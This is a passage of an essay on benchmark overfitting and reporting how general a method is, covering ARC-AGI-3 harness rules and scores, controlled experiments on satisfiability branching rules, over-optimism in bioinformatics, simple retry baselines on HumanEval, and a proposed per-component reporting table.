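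S = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, taken from first-time players. An upper limit stops unusually short solutions from distorting the average. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 8% can therefore come from a model that completes a fair number of levels slowly.

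Three features of ARC-AGI-3's design make it harder to prepare for particular games. The first is that most of its games are private. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it calls *semi-private* because they pass through the companies' servers. It reserves the other 55 for its competition.

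Second, the private games differ from the public ones by design. They cover more kinds of game mechanics, with little overlap, so practising on close copies of the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

The third is a novelty test based on program length. The foundation compares the combined length of two programs that each solve one game with the length of a single program that solves both. If the single program is at least 50% shorter, the games are probably too similar. For example, if each game has a 500-line solution, the pair fails if a program of 500 lines or fewer can solve both. But if the two solutions share 400 lines, a combined program needs 400 + 100 + 100 = 600 lines, which is only 40% shorter than 1,000, so the pair passes. The test therefore excludes near-duplicates, but not all games that share most of their solution.

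None of these features prevents a developer from building a solver for the format as a whole. A trial competition in the summer of 2025 had three public games and three hidden ones. The winner scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture, and the runner-up kept a map of the game states it had seen. Both entries searched for a solution by trying as many actions as they could. This worked on hidden games because all the games use the same few kinds of action.

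It is also unclear how the public and private games compare in difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder for both people and AI, but by late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* described the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's July scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the earlier description better. The foundation watches the gap between the two sets for signs of overfitting, but the gap is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be for a model with no special preparation.

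### The harness experiment

The foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. An agent is overfitted to specific tasks if its builder knew the games it would be tested on. It is overfitted to the domain if someone built it to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training it on similar games or by writing strategies into its harness. Private games can expose the first kind but not the second, since a good strategy for all ARC-AGI-3 games works on the private ones too. In March 2026 the foundation therefore tested models for its official leaderboard without a harness, giving every model the same short prompt and no tools.

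To justify this, the foundation described an experiment in which it hired researchers to build general harnesses, aimed at three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model use Python code to search and process the record of its own moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game, BP35, stayed at 0%. The foundation concluded that engineered harnesses can't measure progress towards general intelligence, because success on games their builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

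The two results don't support that conclusion well. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the researchers were targeting, so by the foundation's own description both were unseen. The harness worked on one and failed on the other, which is partial transfer. Its lookup tool was also general, not a set of rules for particular games.

The Duke team's score on the whole public set supports the same conclusion. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which mostly contains developers' self-reported scores, lists the team's agent at 50.2%. This is an average over 25 games, so the scores total 25 × 50.2 = 1,255. Even if the agent scored 100 on each of the three target games, the other 22 would have to total 955, or about 43 each. This assumes that the agent on the leaderboard is the one from the experiment and that the team did not adjust it for the other games.

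A later result also counts against the foundation's reading. "The Duck", an entry from the company Tufa Labs, won the first interim prize in the foundation's 2026 competition by doing better than every other entry on private games nobody had seen. In this entry, a small open model writes and runs Python as it plays. The foundation itself compared the design to the Duke harness, whose approach it had presented as an example of narrow engineering.

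The foundation's distrust of scores on public games is easier to defend. The foundation released a program that completes all the public games by replaying human moves, and the community leaderboard lists a "Human Intelligence Harness" that scores 95.3%. By late July several agents had reported 99% or more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 98.98% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, but they used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. This may well be a general skill, but scores on public games can't show whether it is.

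### Is it arbitrary to ban harnesses?

A commenter on Hacker News argued that the ban is unnecessary because harnesses that overfit will score badly on the hidden games anyway. This is right about harnesses made for particular games, but the foundation's worry is about harnesses made for the format, which would do well on hidden games and still be useless for anything else.

In July 2026, OpenAI raised the more serious objection that the official test had always had a harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. After every move, the official software discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages, so the model gradually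 lost its record of the game.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called *compaction*, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both settings were already standard in ChatGPT and Codex, so nobody had designed them for ARC.

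The foundation had defended its set-up partly by comparing models with people, who solve the games without external tools the first time they see them. But people remember what they were thinking one move ago, so discarding a model's reasoning makes the test less like the one people take.

Outsiders also can't check whether a company complies with the ban, because the company could use tools behind its own interface, where the foundation would not see them. A memory system would count as part of the model if the model's maker ran it on its own servers, but as a forbidden harness if an outside researcher added it to the same model.

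The foundation had already answered this in its March paper, arguing that good general ideas from harnesses end up inside models. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model is made to write out its reasoning step by step. This began as an outside technique applied to OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. If the pattern holds, scores on a test without harnesses will eventually reflect every idea that proves general, but not ideas that only help on ARC.

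Compaction and retained reasoning fit this pattern, since by July they were standard features of a commercial product. But the official test did not use them, so its scores did not reflect ideas that had already met the foundation's own criterion for generality. The reply also depends on companies adopting ideas because they are general. A company could equally train a model on ARC-like games, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

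### How the official rules changed

The foundation had begun to change its rules before OpenAI complained. When it tested Claude Opus 4.8, it rewrote the standard prompt to invite the model to pass notes to itself along with each move, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, a record at the time.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded to OpenAI with what was in effect a new criterion. He accepted general settings if their makers had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all customers could use them, but still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He admitted that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings, but accepted this as long as the settings and costs are clear.

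Under the new criterion, the foundation judges a component by where it came from instead of whether it sits inside or outside the model. Origin is a better guide to generality, because a memory feature that thousands of developers use for other work is unlikely to contain knowledge of ARC. The foundation must also trust what companies tell it about a feature's origins.

In September the foundation began to report results from two harnesses. The *Standard* harness is the same minimal interface for every company, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports both results for that model on the semi-private games.

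| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, probably because there the model had to reconstruct its understanding from its notes at every move. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each against $26,000 to $50,000. All of these runs exceeded the $10,000 limit still in the foundation's policy.

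According to the foundation, the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other estimates what a model can do with the equipment its maker intended. Mixing scores from the two exaggerates progress. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including one by The Next Web, which later pointed out the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8% in two months.

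The policy also has an economic defence. The foundation normally verifies commercial models only if the company earns more than $10 million a month from its interface, on the theory that paying customers with varied needs will push the company towards general models. This probably discourages companies from releasing a model that is good only at ARC, but not from adding ARC-like games to the training of a model that is good at many other things.

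### Where scores stand in late 2026

In March, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The leading models now complete nearly all of it when they can use their makers' memory features. The Standard scores below for the three newest models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The highest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
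|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |

The harness changes how the models rank. Fable 5.2 leads by more than ten points with the Standard harness but trails GPT-6.2 Astra slightly without it. The harness also affects how close a model appears to human performance. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

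Smaller models do far worse on ARC-AGI-3, including some that do well on ARC-AGI-2. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.8%. The gap could arise because models can learn the format of ARC-AGI-2 from large numbers of practice puzzles. But ARC-AGI-3's games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles don't, and its squared scoring formula pushes slow players towards zero. We can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

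The same uncertainty applies to the leading models. When Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% in July, Anthropic did not explain the jump. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* called targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes, and reported that independent tests suggested narrower gains. The foundation regards GPT-6 Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of human-level general intelligence, noting that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. Its team also says that recent AI proofs in mathematics, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, draw on the same planning, memory and exploration skills as the games. The proofs show that leading models can do much more than play ARC games, but they don't show how much of the models' scores on the games comes from practice with similar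 ones.

Purpose-built solvers now have their own place in the competition, which requires entries to run offline on limited hardware and winners to publish their code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes these entries as purpose-built. In the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24.03%, and Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. Alexis Fox, who was also first author of the Duke team's agent, won first prize for the best paper with co-authors. Like that agent, their winning approach lets a model use code to search its complete history.

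Even these entries are less specialised than those of 2020. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open language model in Codex, a general coding harness. In the games, it tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and records in files what it has confirmed or ruled out. It doesn't train on the test games. On the competition's public leaderboards, its best entries scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Much of the engineering went into compressing a 176-billion-parameter model to fit the permitted hardware, so it was tailored more to the contest's limits than to its puzzles. Some submissions also used weights trained by reinforcement learning, and Frieder attributes the results to many choices together, so the scores don't show how well a general agent would do alone.

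The foundation relies on releasing a new version about once a year to stay ahead of leaks and training aimed at the test. That may be too slow, since GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its release. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

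## What should a report say so that readers can judge how general a method is?

The ARC Prize Foundation considers why a company developed a memory feature when deciding whether to allow it in its official tests. Readers can't learn this from a score, but the people who built a method can explain why they included each part. This practice could be called *first-principles reporting*. For each component, the researcher names the property of the problem that the component exploits, states whether she chose the component before or after seeing benchmark scores, and predicts where it will fail.

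The flight-booking agent's designer would write that the stored page address works only while the airline keeps the same addresses, that she added it because it raised the score, and that she expects it to fail on every other site. A travel agency that uses ten sites would then know that the 95% score doesn't apply to its work. It could also check the prediction by trying the agent on one other site, which takes much less work than building a hidden test.

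### Controlled experiments instead of races

To fill in such an entry honestly, a researcher has to know what each component does. Hooker argues that competitions between complete programs rarely provide this knowledge. Competitors put their best ideas into their programs, so any two programs differ in many ways at once and nobody can tell which difference decided the result. Hooker compares this to structural engineers learning only from contests between whole bridges. The most informative trials usually happen while a designer is choosing between components, but they are informal and papers seldom include them.

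Hooker proposes controlled experiments instead, in which the researcher changes only one component of the program and runs it on problems generated to differ in one property. To study several properties together, she can generate a set of problems for every combination of their values. Three problem sizes, three densities, and problems with or without a solution give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 sets. Comparing sets that differ only in density shows the effect of density, and repeating the comparison at each size shows whether density matters more for large problems.

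These problems are unrealistic because they are meant to test an explanation. Hooker would reserve benchmarks for finished products. He would also measure what the explanation predicts, such as the number of steps in a search, instead of running time. The comparison would then no longer depend on programming skill, computer speed or the decades experts have spent refining older programs.

Hooker admits that there is no easy way to tell which properties are important, so it is hard to know which to vary. In the satisfiability problem, described below, random problems are nearly all hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is close to a critical value. Practical problems with the same ratio vary greatly in difficulty, because they contain structures that almost never occur at random. A researcher who generated only random problems might therefore wrongly conclude that the ratio determines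 difficulty.

### One explanation refuted, another still standing

Hooker's main example comes from programs that solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every formula, or *clause*, in a list true. For example, no choice satisfies all four of "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". A common type of solver sets one variable to true or false, simplifies the clauses, and moves on to another variable. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other value. Its *branching rule* determines which variable it sets next and which value it tries first.

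The Jeroslow–Wang rule was known to work well. It gives each *literal* L, meaning a variable or its negation, the score

J(L) = Σ 2^(−nᵢ),

where the sum runs over the clauses that contain L, and nᵢ is the number of literals in clause i. A two-literal clause adds 1/4 and a three-literal clause adds 1/8, so a literal that appears in one of each scores 3/8. The solver makes the highest-scoring literal true.

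The rule's inventors thought it worked because it leaves a problem that is more likely to have a solution. A clause with n literals rules out 2^(−n) of all possible choices, and making L true satisfies every clause that contains L, so the rule removes the clauses that rule out the most choices. Hooker and Vinay (1995), in *Branching Rules for Satisfiability*, called this the satisfaction hypothesis. They proposed a rival, the simplification hypothesis, that the rule works because it leaves simpler problems. Most of a typical search is spent in branches that contain no solution, so a solver gains more from finishing those branches quickly than from guessing where a solution lies.

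They built nine branching rules into the same plain solver and ran each on 152 problems in 11 classes. Three of the rules tested the explanations most directly.

| Rule | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| J(L) − J(not L), a fuller estimate of the chance of a solution | Satisfaction: better than the original rule | Slower in 9 of 11 classes |
| J(not L), the reverse of the original rule | Satisfaction: much worse than the original, perhaps worse than random choice | About as good as the original in 8 classes, and faster than random choice in 9 |
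| J(x) + J(not x), which counts both values of a variable x | Simplification: better than the original rule | Faster in 10 of 11 classes, significantly so in 5 |

The results are strong evidence against the satisfaction hypothesis but weaker evidence for the simplification hypothesis. Hooker and Vinay modelled simplification by estimating how many clauses would shrink to a single literal, which immediately fixes a variable's value. In their model, a clause with k literals shrinks this far with probability 2^(−(k−1)), or a quarter of the time for a three-literal clause. But when they added up the expected number for both values of a variable, the total was the same for every variable, so the model gave no basis for choosing between variables. They got the two-sided rule by dropping a term from the formula. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of simplification more than it supports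 this model.

The ranking of the rules also varied between classes of problem. On problems about faults in electronic circuits, the two-sided rule took about 170 seconds and the original took 5, although that class had only two problems. Hooker and Vinay used an existing library of problems, so they could not vary one property of the circuits at a time to find out why. To do that, they would have needed to generate problems, as Hooker recommends.

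Hooker and Vinay left every other technique that speeds up a solver out of their study, so that only the branching rule could explain the differences in results. Hooker points out that the study contributed nothing by the usual standards, because other solvers were faster.

### What a paper hides when it reports only the winner

Most papers present the final version of a method and leave out the earlier ones. In *Over-optimism in bioinformatics* (2010), Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues used one of their own failures to show how misleading this can be. They had tried to improve predictions about patients from gene activity by adding information about which genes work together. The idea seemed promising but did not reduce errors. They then worked through the choices that a researcher hoping for a positive result might make.

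They had four datasets, 12 ways of selecting genes, and ten variants of the method besides the original. On the smallest dataset, with 22 samples, the original method's error ranged from 15.9% to 27.4% depending on how they selected the genes. Choosing the best variant as well lowered the error to 12.9%, which was 1.7 to 26.9 percentage points lower than the errors of five rival methods. A paper that reported only that dataset could have made the method look like a clear success.

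The team then tried each dataset's winning combination on the other three.

| Dataset | Error with the combination chosen on this dataset | Error with combinations chosen on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia (72 samples) | 2.5% | 2.9% to 7.9% |
| CLL, another leukaemia (22 samples) | 12.9% | 18.0% to 27.4% |
| Breast cancer (286 samples) | 34.2% | 34.5% to 38.4% |
| Prostate cancer (102 samples) | 7.8% | 11.5% to 15.2% |

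On every dataset, the combination chosen on that dataset did best. The same variant of the method did best on both leukaemia datasets, but with different ways of selecting genes, so the difference between 12.9% and 18.0% on CLL comes entirely from gene selection. A report that counted variants of the method but not the settings used with it would not have shown this.

Some of the apparent success is luck. *Over-optimism in biostatistics and bioinformatics* (Boulesteix, Jelizarow and colleagues, 2010) describes a related test in which researchers shuffled the patients' labels so that the genes contained no information about them. They ran many standard prediction methods on each shuffled dataset and kept the lowest error, which was typically 31% for colon cancer data and 41% for prostate cancer data.

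Jelizarow and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to having too few samples, and expect it to disappear with hundreds of thousands. More samples do remove the bias that comes from luck, but a method can still be customised to a benchmark that measures every score precisely. Researchers with very large benchmarks therefore also need to report what they tried.

### Coding agents that did no better than trying again

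Readers can also misjudge which part of a method works. *AI Agents That Matter* gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. In 2024, several of the benchmark's best-scoring agents added elaborate procedures to a language model. LDB ran and debugged the model's code, Reflexion had the model review its mistakes, and LATS explored alternative solutions.

The team compared them with very simple strategies. "Retry" prompts the model again, up to five times in all, if its code fails the problem's example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually increases the randomness of the model's answers. The table shows averages over five runs, all with GPT-4.

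| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

The warming retry strategy did as well as the best complex agents, within the margin of error, for less than half the cost. Reflexion and LATS scored slightly below GPT-4 alone. Researchers had widely credited planning, reflection and debugging for high scores on this benchmark, but the team knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with any of the team's retry strategies.

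The published scores gave no good reason to credit debugging or reflection, but this doesn't show that they are useless. GPT-4 alone already scored within about ten points of the maximum, and the team notes that such procedures may help on harder programming tasks. Repeated attempts also beat the harness search in Wang and colleagues' 2026 study.

Retrying also exploits the example tests that come with HumanEval's problems, which a program can use to check whether to try again. Many tasks have no such check, and repeating some of them does harm. A flight-booking agent that tried again after a confusing error message might buy a second ticket. Readers can't infer this limit from the 93.2% score, but they could easily see it if the report said that the method relies on example tests.

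### What to report

A report should say how many variants the designers tried and how much computing and labour went into tuning, for the rival methods as well as the new one. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of each method's variants have a standard deviation of 2.24, as in the earlier invented example with 100 variants. If a designer tries 100 variants of her own method and ten of its rival, her best will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the rival's best 1.54. Her method will then lead by 0.97 × 2.24, or about 2.2 points, only because she tried more variants of it. About 0.4 points, a fifth of that lead, would carry over to a new family.

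In *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019) accept settings that are defaults, come from experience or published work, or result from a systematic search, but they warn against treating some methods differently from others. They also recommend including a simple baseline. The HumanEval results suggest that this baseline should have the same language model as the new method and at least as large a budget.

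Readers also need to know which settings stayed fixed across problem families. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish a *fully specified* algorithm, which has every setting filled in, from one that leaves some open. If a team retunes for each game, its scores measure the algorithm together with the tuning. Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing settings in one round of runs and comparing algorithms in another. They also recommend checking whether the best value of a setting is at the edge of the range tried, because a better one may lie beyond it. These practices make comparisons fairer but don't show whether the settings suit other environments.

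Researchers can show what each component contributes by removing one at a time and rerunning the method. Shi and Zhang did something similar with engineering simulations, and found that tutorials helped but an instruction to reflect did not. The results can mislead if two components fix the same errors, because removing either one alone then changes nothing. Researchers should also repeat the removals on a family that the designers did not use, because a component that helps only on the original benchmark can look as valuable there as one that helps everywhere.

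*Over-optimism in bioinformatics research* (Boulesteix, 2010) recommends two stages for choosing new families of data. Researchers first develop the method on example data and define its area of application as precisely as they can. They then test it on other data from that area and report all the results. They may leave out kinds of data on which they expect it to do badly, as long as their paper states the restriction and doesn't present the method as general.

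Recent advice on AI research covers parts of this list. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* calls for tests on several families of language models and a control with random rewards. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) says that comparisons of agents should disclose the harness. Older guidance covers other parts, but the ten headline recommendations from Weber and colleagues don't include a count of discarded variants or a prediction of where a method will fail.

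### An example of a completed report

Suppose a designer develops a flight-booking agent on one airline's website. She spends $600 trying 40 variants and then describes the agent's three main components.

| Component | Property it exploits | How she chose it | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the address of the search page | The site keeps its addresses | After seeing scores, from 3 options | On any other site |
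| Checks the price again before paying | Prices can change during a booking | Before seeing scores | No benefit where prices are fixed |
| Repeats a failed search up to 5 times | Searches fail at random, and repeating one is harmless | Repetition before seeing scores; the limit of 5 afterwards, from 10 options | On sites that block repeated searches |

She then tests the agent on five other airlines' sites without changing any settings. As a baseline, she gives the same language model a web browser and a one-sentence instruction.

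| Version | Original site | Five other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 92% | 31% |
| Without the stored address | 84% | 63% |
| Without the price check | 85% | 25% |
| Without repeated searches | 86% | 24% |
| Baseline | 74% | 55% |

An ordinary paper might report only that the agent beat the baseline by 92% to 74%. But the full agent does much worse than the baseline on the other sites. The stored address causes this, as the designer predicted, and without it the agent beats the baseline on those sites by eight points. The airline should keep the stored address, but a travel agency should remove it. The price check and the repeated searches help on the original site and the others, which is evidence that they are more general.

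The report also shows what remains unknown. If none of the five sites blocks repeated searches, the prediction about those searches is still untested. The designer hasn't removed two components together, so she can't tell whether the price check and the repeated searches partly do the same job.

### Explanations written afterwards

A designer can find a general-sounding reason for almost any component once she knows it works. She might write that the stored address "reduces navigation errors", which is true on the original site and suggests it would help elsewhere. Such a reason is harder to find when she has to name the property the component depends on and predict a failure.

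An explanation can also be wrong even when its author believes it and gives it in advance. The inventors of the Jeroslow–Wang rule arrived at a good rule from a rationale that Hooker and Vinay's experiments contradicted. Hooker and Vinay call this "a stroke of luck". A plausible rationale is therefore weak evidence that a method is general. The evidence is stronger when the rationale leads to predictions that could easily have failed and other people confirm them.

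The same case shows why journals shouldn't demand a correct explanation before they publish a method. People used the Jeroslow–Wang rule successfully while its accepted explanation was wrong. Boulesteix adds that nobody expects a researcher to develop a method with pen and paper, try it once and write it up, since most good ideas need many rounds of improvement. First-principles reporting can allow for this by letting researchers write "it raised the score and we don't know why" for a component. Readers then know that only tests on other families can show whether the component is general.

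Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show that a system can do something impressive, from scientific studies, which try to explain how an algorithm behaves. They value both but think it harmful to confuse them. A team that has built a record-breaking agent could reasonably publish it as a demonstration without claiming to know which of its ideas would help elsewhere.

### Can readers trust the disclosures?

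A more serious weakness is that readers can't see which variants a team discarded or when it made its choices. Even honest researchers may miscount the variants they tried. Jelizarow and colleagues point out that developing a method can take months, that researchers add variants in response to early results or suggestions from colleagues at conferences, and that they forget some of what they tried. Published code lets others test the final method on new data, but it need not include the abandoned versions.

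Automated research could make the count more reliable. The search program in *Meta-Harness*, for instance, worked from a complete record of earlier attempts. But people still decide which searches to publish, and a team could run ten and describe one. CASC, the theorem-proving competition, requires entrants to describe their tuning but also tests their systems on unseen problems, so it doesn't rely on the descriptions alone.

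Advance registration would help with timing. Medical researchers often register a trial's plan before they collect results, which makes it harder to change the question afterwards. Boulesteix doubts that such plans suit the development of new methods, because nobody can predict where the search will lead. But registration would fit the second of the two stages Boulesteix recommends, which begins once development is finished. The designer could then freeze the method, publish a dated list of test families with her predictions for each, and report every result.

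Registering a prediction would prevent a researcher from rewriting it after a failed test, but she could still run the test privately first if the problems are already public. Using hidden problem families would prevent that. Registration also works only if people follow it up, and Boulesteix notes that in medicine it has often done little to reduce the bias towards publishing positive results.

### What neutral teams add

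Other researchers can check a method without relying on its designers. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2013), Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster surveyed papers introducing new methods and found that they often reported the new method as better than existing ones but never as worse. They called for *neutral comparison studies*, whose authors have no stake in any of the methods and choose the methods, data and measures rationally. Later descriptions add that the authors should be about equally experienced with every method.

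In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) estimated how much difference neutrality makes. They collected 27 studies of methods for preparing data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. In the papers that introduced a new method, it ranked above an older one in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. When other researchers later compared the same pairs, the newer method still ranked higher more often than not, but only in 64.3% of cases. The survey recorded which method ranked higher but not by how much, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral.

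The gap can arise without favouritism. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two pairs of methods, each pair designed for the same task, and tested each method under the conditions originally used to evaluate the other. Three of the four did worse, mainly because the datasets were different. The team suggests that differences in expertise and intended field of application may contribute to such gaps. A method that does worse on the other method's data may still suit its intended use, but this is hard to judge unless its authors have stated that use.

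Neutral teams also depend on good reporting. The experiment included only four methods partly because the team needed public code that reproduced each paper's results, and most of the papers they considered did not provide it.

Researchers running a neutral comparison also have many choices to make. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. It tried every combination of nine selections of datasets, two measures of success, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of combining scores, giving 288 analyses. Twelve of the methods came first or second in at least one analysis. The other, which ignores all information about individual patients, came as high as third.

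The result shows that a single ranking from a neutral team can reflect arbitrary choices, even if the team is honest and doesn't search all 288 analyses for the most convenient one. Some methods still did well much more often than others. The measure of success and the selection of datasets affected the rankings most, so a neutral report should show how the ranking changes when the team varies these two choices.

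Neutral comparisons usually show which method did better without explaining why, so they don't replace Hooker's controlled experiments. They could be more informative if designers published predictions for each component. A neutral team could then choose problem families where the designer expects the method to work and others where she expects it to fail, and test it on both.
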